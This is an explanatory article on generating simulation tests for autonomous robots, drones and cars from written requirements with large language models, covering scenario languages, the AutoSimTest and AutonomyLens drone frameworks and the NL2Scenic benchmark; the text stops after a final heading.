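# Generating simulation tests for autonomous robots from written requirements with large language models

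## How a written requirement becomes a simulation test

To test an autonomous robot in simulation, engineers run its control software in a computer model of the world and observe what it does. They do this for drones, delivery robots and self-driving cars, largely because the events they most want to test are rare, dangerous or hard to repeat outdoors. A test usually starts from a requirement, a written sentence about what the robot must do, which someone then has to turn into a file that a simulator can load. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for part of this work.

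### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the robot software that the simulation tests. In a driving test, the *ego vehicle* is the vehicle that this software controls. The simulator computes the physics, produces the camera images or other sensor readings that the software takes as input, and moves the robot according to the software's commands. CARLA, which appears often in this literature, simulates city driving, while Webots simulates robots more generally.

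A *scenario* describes the place, conditions, other actors and events that the system under test meets in one simulated run. A separate rule, the *oracle*, determines from the run whether the system passed or failed. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) follows the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 21448 in defining a test case as a scenario plus pass/fail criteria.

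An example from outside driving shows why it matters to separate the scenario from the oracle. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, simulate three rovers that must fetch three items from a hazardous area. In their scenario, one rover's GPS reading freezes five seconds into the run, and the rover drives into a forbidden zone and is lost. Their oracle passes a run if at least two rovers survive and all the items are brought back. The test passed because the other two rovers survived and the command centre reassigned the lost rover's item to one of them. The same run would have failed under an oracle that forbade losing any rover.

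### From words to numbers

A simulator needs numbers, so a requirement written in words has to be translated into them. The usual account of this translation comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which defines three levels of detail and follows a single example through them.

The top level is the *functional scenario*, which describes a situation in plain language, such as "a car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve." The *logical scenario* replaces the words with parameters, each with a range and optionally a probability distribution. The curve becomes a radius, the lanes get widths, and the vehicles get positions along the lane. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. A *concrete scenario* has one value from each range, and only concrete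 scenarios can be run. Menzel and colleagues wanted all three levels because car makers' safety process has contradictory requirements for scenarios. Experts have to be able to discuss a scenario in ordinary language, and a machine has to be able to execute it the same way twice.

ASAM, the association that publishes the automotive standard OpenSCENARIO, adds a level between the written description and the parameter ranges. An *abstract scenario* is formal enough for software to read but states only the intent, for example that an emergency vehicle cuts in from the right on any road with at least two lanes. In its *Scenario abstraction* chapter, ASAM calls the conversion from natural language "often dependent on user experience or subjective interpretation". Researchers now give this step to language models. The later steps are more mechanical, but ASAM warns that a logical scenario can include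 impossible combinations, such as a duration, a distance and a speed that contradict one another.

### What Scenic and OpenSCENARIO describe

A *scenario language* is a programming or markup language for describing scenarios. Scenic, an academic one, is probabilistic. A Scenic program defines a distribution over possible scenes, and each run samples one. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Scenic*, use traffic to explain why such a language is needed. If a dozen cars are placed on a map at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. Scenic lets the engineer specify the properties that matter and randomize the rest.

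The following fragment combines constructions from Scenic's *Dynamic Scenarios* tutorial. A stationary car pulls out as the ego vehicle approaches.

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model
behavior WaitUntilClose(threshold=15):
    while (distance from self to ego) > threshold:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
start = new Point on road
ego = new Car at start
other = new Car visible, with behavior WaitUntilClose(Range(10, 20))
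require eventually (distance from ego to other) < 10
terminate when (distance to start) >= 50
```

- `model` loads a library that defines roads, lanes and cars.
- `behavior` names a routine for an actor, with a trigger distance of 15 metres unless the program gives another.
- `while` and `wait` keep that actor still for as long as the ego vehicle is farther away than the trigger distance.
- `do` then sets it driving along its lane.
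- `start` is a random point on the road.
- `ego` puts the ego vehicle there. The line gives it no behaviour, since the driving has to come from the system under test.
- `other` places a second car somewhere the ego vehicle can see and draws its trigger distance from between 10 and 20 metres.
- `require eventually` makes Scenic discard any run in which the two cars never come within 10 metres of each other, and sample a new one.
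- `terminate when` ends the run once the ego vehicle is 50 metres from its start.

The `require` line discards runs in which the intended encounter did not take place. It does not evaluate how the ego vehicle drove, so it is not an oracle.

OpenSCENARIO is the industrial counterpart, and the name covers two different languages. The older is an XML file format, which reached version 1.4.0 in May 2026. ASAM's *Introduction* to it describes a storyboard of acts and manoeuvres. When a trigger condition becomes true, an event fires and starts an action, such as a lane change. The road network is stored in a separate file. Test verdicts are explicitly out of scope, so an OpenSCENARIO XML file can't be a complete test by itself.

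The newer language reads more like Python and defines scenarios through constraints. An ASAM tutorial starts with an English description of a lead vehicle swerving out of the lane and revealing a stopped vehicle to the ego vehicle behind. The code requires the lead vehicle to end one phase in the ego vehicle's lane, 20 to 200 metres ahead of it. It deliberately omits initial speeds so that the simulation tool can choose any values that satisfy the constraints. The engineer can set a target, such as ten swerves to each side, to check whether the tool has tried enough variations.

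### What a language model does in this process

A large language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation to the text so far. To turn a requirement into a test, an engineer writes a prompt containing the requirement, an instruction, and usually some documentation of the target format with a few example sentences and the code for each. The model's output is a draft of the *scenario artifact*, a scenario in a structured form that people can review and a program can process. In *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that some driving researchers have the model write the simulator's input directly, while others have it write an *intermediate format*, a simpler structured form that ordinary software then converts. Many systems add a *repair loop*, which returns error messages to the model so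 that it can correct its output, usually for a limited number of tries. The model tends to fill in whatever the requirement leaves out with something plausible, and the output may not show which parts are guesses. This is a good reason to treat the output as a proposal for a developer to review, as Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) do in *AutonomyLens*, a framework for testing drones.

### A constructed example: the delivery robot and the van

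This invented requirement illustrates how much can be left to guess even when a requirement sounds precise: "the delivery robot shall stop at least 0.5 m from a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van". The table lists the fields that its scenario artifact needs, plus the oracle, and marks what the requirement leaves open.

| Field | Given by the sentence | OPEN |
|---|---|---|
| Place | nothing | pavement or roadway, width, slope, surface |
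| Robot | a delivery robot in motion | start position, route, speed, load |
| Van | parked | position, size, distance from the robot's route |
| Pedestrian at the start | behind the van | exact position, height, whether truly hidden |
| Trigger | nothing | the event that sets the pedestrian moving: a robot distance or a clock time |
| Pedestrian's movement | out from behind the van | speed, direction, whether the person then halts or walks on |
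| Conditions | nothing | light, rain, sensor faults |
| End of the run | nothing | at standstill, or after a time limit |
| Oracle | stopped, at least 0.5 m away | which points to measure between, and who is at fault if the person walks up to a stopped robot |

Commercial scenario libraries require much the same details. The parameters of Foretellix's *Crossing person*, a ready-made scenario for testing road vehicles, include the pedestrian's start position, side of approach, trigger event and walking speed.

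Careless values in the open fields can make the test useless. If the pedestrian appears too far away, the robot has so much time to stop that even software that notices people far too late will pass. If the pedestrian appears too close, no robot could stop in time, so a failure is not evidence of a software fault. If the trigger is set to a point that is not on the robot's route, the pedestrian never appears. The robot then drives past the van, and an oracle that checks only the distance to the pedestrian records a pass.

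A subtler fault is a pedestrian who stands beside the van in full view from the start. Scenic could not reliably rule this out before version 3, because it ignored objects that block the line of sight. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) added ray tracing, which checks what an object hides, in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*. In their example, a car crosses behind buildings, and the line `require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75` keeps only the runs in which that car stays out of sight until it is within 75 metres. A similar line with a much shorter distance would suit the pedestrian hidden by the van.

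### Well-formed, executable, faithful

A scenario is *well-formed* if it obeys the grammar or schema of its format. Software can check this instantly without starting a simulator. OpenSCENARIO XML files are checked against a published schema, to which valid files "shall conform" according to ASAM's *Scope* chapter.

A scenario is *executable* if the simulator can load it and run it to the end without error. A grammatically correct file can still fail, for example because it names a van model that the simulator does not have or places the pedestrian inside the van. Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, cite earlier work on recreating road crashes in which a small model trained for the task wrote Scenic scripts that compiled 99.9% of the time, but only 58.7% produced a valid CARLA simulation.

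A scenario is *faithful* if its run contains the situation that the requirement specifies. A scenario must be executable to be faithful, but running to the end is not evidence that it is faithful. An executable scenario that is not faithful is a *silent failure* because it produces no error message, as when the robot rolls past an empty pavement. The problem is older than language models. ASAM's *Key terminology* already acknowledges that a user may request a cut-in, run it, and observe something different.

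Tests in which the pedestrian appears too far away or too close are harder to classify. They match the literal wording of the requirement, since a person does step out from behind a parked van. But a requirement to stop makes sense only when the robot has to stop and is able to, so it seems better to count that as part of the situation the requirement describes. On this reading, both tests are unfaithful, though a checker that looks only for a pedestrian and a van will still accept them.

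### Before language models

For a long time, people translated requirements into tests entirely by hand. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes driving tests before 2017 as relying on road mileage and expert-defined cases. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock showed that demonstrating safety by mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving, and attention shifted to scenarios, which still required a lot of scripting. As late as 2021, *SceML*, which proposed drawing scenarios as graphical models, reported that an expert still had to write every new CARLA scenario from scratch.

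Model-based testing offered more automation. Software derives systematic tests from a formal model of everything the system may do, but an engineer has to write that model, and Peleska and colleagues argue that a single complete model becomes too complex to be practical for teams of cooperating robots. The idea of starting from the written requirement predates large language models by some years. Peleska and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Sarmiento and colleagues that used Petri nets, a formal notation for chains of events, to generate test scenarios from natural-language requirements.

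The other approach used templates. *From Functional to Logical Scenarios* (2019) converted keyword-based descriptions into parameter ranges for simulation. In Menzel and colleagues' account, each term in the vocabulary must be mapped to parameters individually, so a scheme of this kind cannot translate a word that nobody has entered.

Language models removed the need for a fixed vocabulary. An early system from 2023 let users build up a driving scenario in dialogue with a model. ScenicNL then turned California crash reports into Scenic programs. ChatScene split a description into parts, retrieved a code snippet for each and assembled the snippets into a script. Bauerfeind and colleagues found that ScenicNL relied on outdated programming interfaces and that ChatScene's published scenarios used Scenic 2 syntax, which causes problems with the current release.

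### Why drones and open terrain fare worse

Nearly all of the work just described concerns cars, partly because the languages make road scenes easy to describe. In the Scenic library that Fremont and colleagues use for their driving examples, a car with no further details is placed at a random point on a road, facing the direction of traffic, so two short lines give a sensible scene. "Lane", "intersection" and "ahead" also have exact meanings on a road map. A forest or field has no such map, so the engineer has to state, or the language model has to invent, much more.

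The missing details also differ for drones, whose tests may depend on gusts, altitude, or satellite positioning that degrades near a cliff. *AURORA* (2026), which addresses joint tests of drones and ground vehicles, observes that language-driven generators mainly target ground traffic, whereas air-ground scenarios tie road geometry to three-dimensional flight, sensing, communication and the timing of events. Scenic was essentially two-dimensional until 2023, so it could not model flight properly. It even rejected a robot vacuum under a table as a collision, because the two outlines overlap when seen from above.

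Scenic 3 fixed the geometry, and Vin and colleagues used it to test a robot vacuum in furnished rooms scattered with toys. With 16 toys on the floor, up to 44% of runs violated the requirement to clean a third of the room within five minutes. Scenic also needs a simulator to run its scenarios. As of September 2025, its *Supported Simulators* page listed mostly driving simulators, along with Webots and a flight simulator that Scenic's interface used for aircraft taxiing on the ground. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Carla-Air* that open-source simulators for driving have rich traffic but no flight dynamics, while those for multirotor drones have accurate flight but poor ground scenes.

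According to ASAM's *Scope* chapter, OpenSCENARIO's newer language is intended more broadly, for driving simulation "or any application that utilizes scenario descriptions", but its built-in vocabulary still describes vehicles, pedestrians and roads. Peleska and colleagues consider OpenSCENARIO strong within its own domain but lacking support for others, so they designed a general-purpose language for their rovers.

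The delivery robot is an intermediate case. One line of Scenic can put a pedestrian on a visible pavement, as in the *Composing Scenarios* tutorial. But if the chosen simulator's library has no delivery robot, an engineer has to define and connect one before a language model can usefully write a scenario about it.

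## Demonstrations on drone software

A demonstration is a working pipeline plus a handful of cases that its builders chose. It can show that such a pipeline is possible, and it often reveals unforeseen obstacles. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSimTest, the most complete demonstration for drones. AutoSimTest takes a developer's request and produces a written analysis of the simulated flight. It uses four *agents*, each a language model with a fixed role and its own instructions.

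### One request through AutoSimTest

Suppose a developer asks for a test of how well a drone tracks a missing person during search and rescue. The first agent looks for relevant accidents in a collection of 205 incidents: 81 from British accident investigations, 74 from a Wikipedia list and 50 from a NASA reporting system. Software converts the request and the incident documents into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and adds the closest matches to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is used here to base tests on real failures, which can be hard to imagine. In one crash that Duvvuru and colleagues describe, a drone was following a person on an electric scooter, switched to following a dog that crossed the path, and hit a tree.

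The agent then writes a *blueprint* in three passages of prose. In the missing-person example, the first describes the environment, a dense forest with uneven ground, fallen logs, wildlife, changing light, fog and light rain. The second gives the mission, which is to find a lost hiker by flying search patterns while avoiding obstacles. The third lists test properties, such as identification accuracy, flight stability and completion time. These have no thresholds, so they can't yet serve as an oracle. For flight stability, for example, someone must still decide how much wobble makes a run fail.

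A person reads the blueprint and either approves it or sends back a comment, such as a request for more varied lighting. A second agent then turns the environment passage into a configuration file for the simulator, and a third turns the mission passage into a file of waypoints and commands for the drone. Their prompts contain a sample of the expected output and a set of rules that limit altitude to 400 feet, speed to between 0 and 30 mph, and wind to between 0 and 50 mph. An ordinary program checks both files against similar rules, and each agent has its own repair loop. After the flight, the fourth agent picks the relevant parameters out of the hundreds in the logs and plots them. A model that can read images then writes a report from the plots.

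A developer approves the prose before it is translated into the files that determine what happens in the simulator, so the rule checker is the only required check on those files.

### Twenty-five out of twenty-five

Duvvuru and colleagues ran the agents on Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. That is small by current standards, so the quality of its writing doesn't indicate how well a 2026 model would write.

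The team first tried the whole process on two city-surveillance drones of its own design. One used PX4 and the other ArduPilot, the two most popular open-source flight controllers (the software that stabilizes and steers a drone). The blueprint specified New York, a 15 m/s wind, buildings and power lines. The generated missions ran unchanged in AirSim, a 3D simulator, for the PX4 drone and in ArduPilot's own simulator for the other. The team confirmed that two details of the blueprint had been copied correctly into the files: the waypoints were in New York, and the AirSim script set the wind to 15 m/s.

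The broader trial covered search and rescue, precision agriculture, environmental monitoring, surveillance and package delivery. The first agent wrote five blueprints for each, and the translating agents produced 25 mission scripts and 25 AirSim settings files, all of which passed validation. Duvvuru and colleagues call them "valid and executable", but they report simulated flights from generated scripts only for city surveillance. The validation compared the scripts and settings with rules and with schemas for hypothetical drones, so it shows that they were well-formed but not that they would run.

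The validator also enforced rules that were already in the prompts, so a perfect score means that the model followed explicit instructions about format and ranges, possibly after corrections. One search-and-rescue rule required only that the missing person's position be a valid geographical location, so a point far outside the search area would pass.

The paper's two sample files show what a check of this kind can miss. The simulator configuration puts the drone's home in Washington State, while the mission file puts the planned home in Zurich. The files are separate illustrations, so the mismatch isn't an error in a test that anyone flew. If they had been used together, though, both would have passed, because each location is valid. The sample mission also gives a cruise speed of 15 with no unit, which breaks the speed rule if it means metres per second (about 34 mph) but not if it means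 miles per hour.

Twenty-five cases are too few to estimate even the rate of format failures precisely. If each set of scripts fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁵. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.11, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as about 11%. At that rate, someone generating a thousand tests could get more than a hundred bad ones.

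The 25 are probably not independent, either. The same model wrote them all, and Duvvuru and colleagues noticed that many had a "similar flavor", such as avoiding obstacles while flying over flooded ground or through smoke. They also measured the overlap between blueprints on a scale from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). It averaged 0.24 for search and rescue and 0.54 for package delivery. If only the five use cases count as independent, the failure rate could be as high as 45% by the same calculation.

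Two of the paper's authors judged the blueprints and rated all 25 relevant and useful. They report a perfect Cohen's kappa of 1. Kappa corrects agreement for chance, using the formula (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). When both raters say yes to everything, observed and expected agreement are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined. The reported kappa therefore adds no information beyond the fact that the raters agreed. Since every blueprint passed, the yes-or-no ratings also can't show which ones are better.

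### What the simulator could not represent

The paper's most useful finding is probably the "huge gap" that Duvvuru and colleagues describe between the blueprints and what the simulation actually ran. One blueprint, for a river rescue, called for the movements of a drowning person, but they found that neither AirSim nor similar drone simulators could produce them.

The table below shows how wide the gap is between the blueprints and the configuration fields. The middle column uses the sample configuration from the AutoSimTest paper. The right-hand column uses Cosys-Lab's *Cosys-AirSim Settings*, which lists the settings for a maintained version of AirSim, leaving out most sensor types.

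| Blueprint element | AutoSimTest sample file | Cosys-AirSim settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, uneven ground | no field | no field |
| Fallen logs, wildlife | no field | no field |
| Changing light | no field | date and time, which move the sun |
| Fog | visibility | no field |
| Light rain | rain intensity | no field |
| Wind (city blueprint) | speed and direction | speed along three axes |
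| Lost hiker | no field | no field |

Some of these elements have to be defined outside the settings file. The terrain belongs to a separate project in Unreal Engine, the game engine AirSim runs on, and ArduPilot's *Using SITL with AirSim* tells users to download or build one. A program can also send commands to a simulator during the run, for example to add an actor. So a simulator can sometimes support an element that has no field in the settings file. In the case of the drowning person, however, the simulator itself lacked the behaviour.

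The field names differ as well. AutoSimTest's sample puts wind under "WindSpeed" inside a weather block, whereas the Cosys-AirSim file uses a top-level entry called "Wind". The team may have used software to convert one into the other. Otherwise, the simulator might ignore the unfamiliar name and use the default wind, which is zero, because Cosys-Lab specifies that any missing setting takes its default value. The test of stability in wind would then run in still air, and the simulator would report no error.

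In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe agents that read the source code of PX4 and ArduPilot, propose possible faults, and write simulator tests for them. Of 428 proposals, 235 (55%) depended on hardware, such as camera mounts or winches, whose physical effects the simulation couldn't show. That percentage doesn't carry over to written requirements, because the proposals came from code. But the system discards untestable proposals before it writes tests, and this order is worth copying because it prevents runs that pass only because nothing happened. None of the rules that Duvvuru and colleagues list for AutoSimTest includes this step.

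### Seven faulty logs and four interviews

To test the analysis agent, Duvvuru and colleagues used PX4's failure-injection tools to make seven flight logs. Each contained one failure, in the GPS, accelerometer, gyroscope, magnetometer, barometer, airspeed sensor or battery. The agent detected all seven failures. In the barometer log, for instance, it identified a spike in altitude about 150 seconds into the flight.

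All seven logs contained a fault, however, so an agent that reported a fault in every flight would have scored just as well. The agent also seems to have had a strong hint about where to look. It reported on five properties for each log, and the ones given for the accelerometer log, such as peak acceleration, all concern the accelerometer. By the calculation used above for the scripts, seven successes in seven logs are also consistent with a miss rate as high as about 35%.

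Liang and colleagues included healthy flights when they tested their own log analyser. It found 19 of 25 faults and raised 3 false alarms on 25 healthy logs. Without a description of the suspected fault, it found 18 faults but raised 11 false alarms. The description therefore mainly reduced false alarms, which AutoSimTest's test on seven logs did not cover. The faults in Liang and colleagues' test were errors in software logic, which are presumably harder to see in a plot than a dead sensor.

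Duvvuru and colleagues also interviewed four drone developers from their own network, who had one to seven years of experience. All four used the analysis agent and three used the scenario agent. They liked the automatic choice of plots best, since the hard part of reading a log is often knowing where to start. One developer asked whether the satellite count had been low. The analysis agent plotted it and added a count of lost messages, which the developer found interesting.

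The scenarios also impressed the participants, with details such as a flight time of 30 minutes and a payload of 1.5 kg. But they said current simulators couldn't run scenarios this complex without substantial engineering work, which matches the team's experience with the drowning person. One developer asked for tests that build up gradually, starting with a simple flight path and then adding obstacles, a limited battery and bad weather. Such tests would make it easier to trace a failure to its cause.

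Duvvuru and colleagues write in their abstract that AutoSimTest "significantly improves the efficiency and scope" of drone testing. The developers' enthusiasm makes this plausible, but the evaluation includes no timed comparison with manual work. The researchers acknowledge that comparing the framework with existing practice would require a formal user study.

### AutonomyLens: a design for the next version

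Agrawal and Zhang, who both co-wrote AutoSimTest, presented AutonomyLens with colleagues in 2026. It replaces the prose blueprint with a scenario artifact that doesn't depend on any particular simulator. The artifact records the objective, the surroundings, the moving actors and the stressors, such as gusts or weak satellite signals. Developers can keep it under version control and reuse it.

A second language-model component, the compiling agent, translates the artifact for whichever simulator the developer has chosen. It produces both configuration files and commands to issue during the run, so it could use simulator features that can't be set in a configuration file. It also fixes random seeds and schedules so that runs are comparable. It still could not represent the drowning person, and the design has no rule for what the agent should do when the simulator lacks something the artifact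 specifies. The agent might report the omission or substitute a person standing still. A list of everything it dropped or replaced would be easy to add.

Each run produces a *scenario trace*, a time-stamped record of what the drone did and what happened around it. A developer could use the record of the environment to check whether the gust arrived while the drone was close to the trees, and so whether the scenario was faithful. A log of the drone's behaviour alone gives at best indirect evidence of that.

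Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a drone tracking a missing person through a forested canyon. It loses the person near dense foliage, just as the wind gusts and the satellite signal degrades. The language model uses the trace to propose an explanation and follow-up tests with stronger gusts, a different path for the person, or an earlier loss of signal. Changing one factor at a time could show which mattered.

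Model output should be treated only as a proposal, whether it is a scenario draft or an explanation of a failure. Explanations should point to specific events, signals and time windows that a developer can check, and offer alternatives when the evidence is ambiguous. This approach is more cautious than that of the AutoSimTest paper, which concluded that developers could use the generated scripts "without any human intervention".

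Agrawal and colleagues describe AutonomyLens as being at "an early architectural stage" and report no generated scenarios or simulated flights. Their figure of a 50% to 80% reduction in validation effort is best read as an expectation, because it comes from initial interviews with practitioners about automating orchestration and analysis. It may also leave out the time the design requires developers to spend reviewing proposals. One problem they leave open is how to choose the next test on a limited budget, since the loop could keep proposing follow-ups indefinitely.

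In the group's more conventional simulation platform, OSS-SLU's *Drone World*, users set up the scenario through a web interface and define safety properties such as a minimum separation between drones. Unlike AutoSimTest's "flight stability", such a property has a threshold, so it can serve as an oracle.

### Other demonstrations from drones and ships

In *UAVBench*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2025) used language models to generate 50,000 drone scenarios that passed checks on structure, geometry, physics and safety. They used the scenarios to write multiple-choice questions for testing language models, so the collection provides little evidence of how the scenarios would work as tests of flight software. *AURORA* comes closer to addressing that question, with 200 prompts and 904 annotated requirements for drones and ground vehicles simulated together.

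Two papers on ships generate test scenarios without interpreting written requirements, so neither is evidence about how well a language model does that. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) generates encounters from recorded traffic. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an automatic search for other vessels' routes that make a ship's collision-avoidance system fail.

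The best evidence on how often valid files fail to produce correct flights comes from a slightly different task, in which a language model writes the drone's mission program and that program is itself the system under test. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) checked 293 generated programs for five kinds of mission, including deliveries, farm surveys and tower inspections. Of these, 151 had valid syntax, used the programming interfaces correctly and appeared to match the request. Only 48 also passed when the simulated flight was checked (the paper gives 44 elsewhere).

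About two-thirds of the programs that passed the first checks, 103 in all, flew incorrectly. That proportion depends heavily on the task. Radio-tower inspection accounted for 64 of the 103, partly because hard missions needed more attempts, while cable inspection and target tracking had none. When Astu and colleagues switched off the flight check in a separate trial, delivery drones hit a building in 8 of 10 runs, and all 10 farm surveys started from the wrong edge of the field.

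Returning the errors to the model raised the number of successful runs from 17 of 50 with one-shot generation to 44 of 50 with up to 15 attempts and feedback from both kinds of check. The second figure may be somewhat too high, because a language model decided whether each flight was acceptable, and in a separate comparison it accepted 3 of 12 flights that experts had rejected. Astu and colleagues then flew three of the accepted missions on a small real drone, once each and with expert supervision, and all three succeeded.

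## Benchmarks that compare generated scenarios with reference programs

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and scores the results the same way, unlike a demonstration on hand-picked cases. In scenario generation, the task is usually an English description, and the model's output is compared with a *reference program* that a person has written or checked for that description. The results below are all for cars, with programs written in Scenic for the CARLA simulator.

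### Success rates before there was a benchmark

Early projects reported success rates on their own data, so their numbers are hard to compare. Elmaaroufi, Shankar and colleagues (2024) presented the first version of ScenicNL, which turns California crash reports into Scenic programs, in *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*. They counted fewer than 30 public Scenic programs, so language models had little to learn from. The models of the time wrote syntactically correct Scenic in 1% of cases when given only a crash report, and in 11% when the prompt also included a few examples.

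The full system reached 90%. It had a model play three crash experts who debated which objects mattered, and it represented unknown details as probability distributions, such as a bell curve centred on 10 for a cyclist's unreported speed. The model then wrote the program in parts, with a repair loop for compiler errors such as missing quotation marks around a truck model's name. The simpler methods had no repair loop, so better prompts alone don't explain the jump from 11% to 90%. Elmaaroufi and colleagues had people rate the full system's programs only for the easiest reports, which involve a single moving road user.

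In a 2025 master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon, Alex Tianyi Xu tried ScenicNL on 100 crashes from another collection, and only about 80% of its scripts compiled. A simpler prompt with examples and step-by-step reasoning reached 90%, according to a summary of the thesis by Bauerfeind and colleagues. Xu also fine-tuned a small model on Scenic, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5Coder mentioned earlier. Training almost eliminated grammar errors, with 99.9% of scripts compiling, but only 58.7% produced valid simulations. Returning errors to the model and swapping maps raised generation rates by only about 2%.

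Zhou and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation measures as one of the field's persistent gaps. Bauerfeind and colleagues tried to fill this gap for Scenic with NL2Scenic, which they released in October 2025.

### 146 descriptions and their programs

NL2Scenic pairs 146 descriptions with Scenic programs. Of these programs, 44 come from Scenic's own library and 33 are adapted from examples for the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Another 40 come from ChatScene. These often didn't match their descriptions, so either the program or the description was corrected. A script generated the remaining 29 by filling a single template with random weather, vehicles and distances.

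The descriptions vary widely in detail. One specifies the exact map coordinates and models of two cars, as well as light rain at noon. Another reads, in full, "The ego vehicle follows a road, when a pedestrian suddenly crosses the street." Neither is a requirement in the sense used here, because neither gives a criterion for passing, and the benchmark has no oracles.

Many of the programs also script the ego vehicle's driving. In ChatScene, separate software drove the ego vehicle, but Bauerfeind and colleagues replaced that software with fixed behaviours that match the descriptions. An engineer testing driving software would have to remove these behaviours. A good score on NL2Scenic is therefore evidence that a model can translate a description into code, which is only part of writing a useful test.

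A script sets the difficulty grades by counting eight features of each reference program and combining them into a score from 0 to 100. Lines of code carry 35% of the weight, custom behaviours and feedback controllers 15% each, and moving actors 12.5%. The team chose the weights by judgement. Since the score doesn't take the description into account, a short, vague sentence can be graded as hard if its reference program is long.

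The team split the collection by difficulty into three equal groups (easy, medium and hard) and drew ten test cases from each, favouring descriptions unlike those already chosen. The other 116 pairs are available as examples for prompts.

### Compiling, generating and resembling

The *compilation rate* is the percentage of generated scripts that are well-formed, meaning that Scenic's parser accepts them. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that a file containing only comments would pass. Scenic, like Python, ignores comments, and the empty program that remains is grammatically valid.

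The *generation rate* is the percentage of scripts from which Scenic can produce a valid CARLA simulation. Scripts that fail during the run still count, so a script can be counted without being executable. That may be why the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model has a generation rate equivalent to 25 scripts out of 30, while the team's expert study had only 21 simulations from it.

Neither rate depends on what the description asked for. To bring that in, NL2Scenic compares each generated script with the reference program. *Edit similarity* starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. For a candidate c and a reference r:

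edit similarity = 1 − lev(c, r) / max(len(c), len(r))

Changing `Range(10, 20)` to `Range(10, 30)` substitutes one of 13 characters, so the edit similarity is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. In a whole program, a change that small barely lowers the score. In one NL2Scenic program, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car when the ego vehicle is within 15 metres. Deleting the 5 would make the pedestrian wait until the ego vehicle is one metre away, and so probably never step out in front of it, but the edit similarity would still be above 0.999. Renaming all the constants would lower the score considerably without changing the simulation.

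The benchmark includes three other text measures. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that two texts share. CrystalBLEU does the same after removing the 500 most common sequences, which in code are mostly boilerplate. ChrF compares sequences of characters.

Bauerfeind and colleagues recommend a combined score that they call EDIT-COMP, the harmonic mean of edit similarity (as a percentage) and compilation rate. GPT-4o with its best prompt had an edit similarity of 64.9 and a compilation rate of 86.67:

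2 × 64.9 × 86.67 / (64.9 + 86.67) ≈ 74.2

The ordinary average would be 75.8. The difference between it and the harmonic mean matters more when one number is very low. If none of the scripts compile, the harmonic mean is zero, however closely they resemble the references.

### Examples in the prompt

The study tested 13 models, each with 14 prompting methods. Four were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and nine were open models specialized in code (six sizes of Qwen2.5Coder and three of CodeLlama). The simplest prompt contained only the description and the output format. Others added examples, step-by-step reasoning with Scenic documentation, or a plan the model wrote beforehand.

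Examples in the prompt helped most, especially when software picked them to suit the task. Like AutoSimTest, this method uses retrieval-augmented generation, but it retrieves stored descriptions instead of accident reports. The three descriptions closest to the new one go into the prompt with their programs, followed by an instruction to return a single program in the same layout. For the sentence about the pedestrian who suddenly crosses, the prompt contained three pedestrian programs. In one, the person crosses and stops short; in another, the person emerges from behind a parked car; and in the third, the ego vehicle is turning left.

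These are the results for GPT-4o on the 30 test cases:

| Prompt | Compilation | Generation | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0% | 0% | 0.24 |
| With three fixed examples | 36.67% | 20% | 0.44 |
| With three retrieved examples | 66.67% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Reasoning steps and documentation | 23.33% | 10% | 0.20 |
| The same, with fixed examples | 53.33% | 26.67% | 0.43 |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 86.67% | 70% | 0.65 |

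Documentation and reasoning steps helped GPT-4o write valid code but didn't bring that code closer to the references. Adding them to retrieved examples lowered the compilation rate for all nine open models. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate, for instance, dropped from 86.67% to 50%. Writing a plan first didn't make up for a lack of examples. When GPT-4o had a plan and documentation but no sample code in the final prompt, between 3% and 13% of its scripts compiled.

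With fixed examples in the prompt, all 30 scripts from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model compiled and produced a simulation, a result no commercial model matched. But their average edit similarity to the references was 0.25. The model probably copied an example from the prompt, largely regardless of the description. If so, the scripts were silent failures that still received perfect scores on both execution measures.

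Copying may also explain part of the gain from retrieval. The retriever never returns the target program, but it can return very similar ones because the test cases and the stored examples come from the same sources. A test case made from the template could have several near-copies among the stored programs. Two of the three programs in the pedestrian prompt contain almost identical crossing routines. So the gain from 36.67% to 66.67% is probably larger than an engineer would see for a requirement unlike anything in the collection.

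### What eleven experts thought

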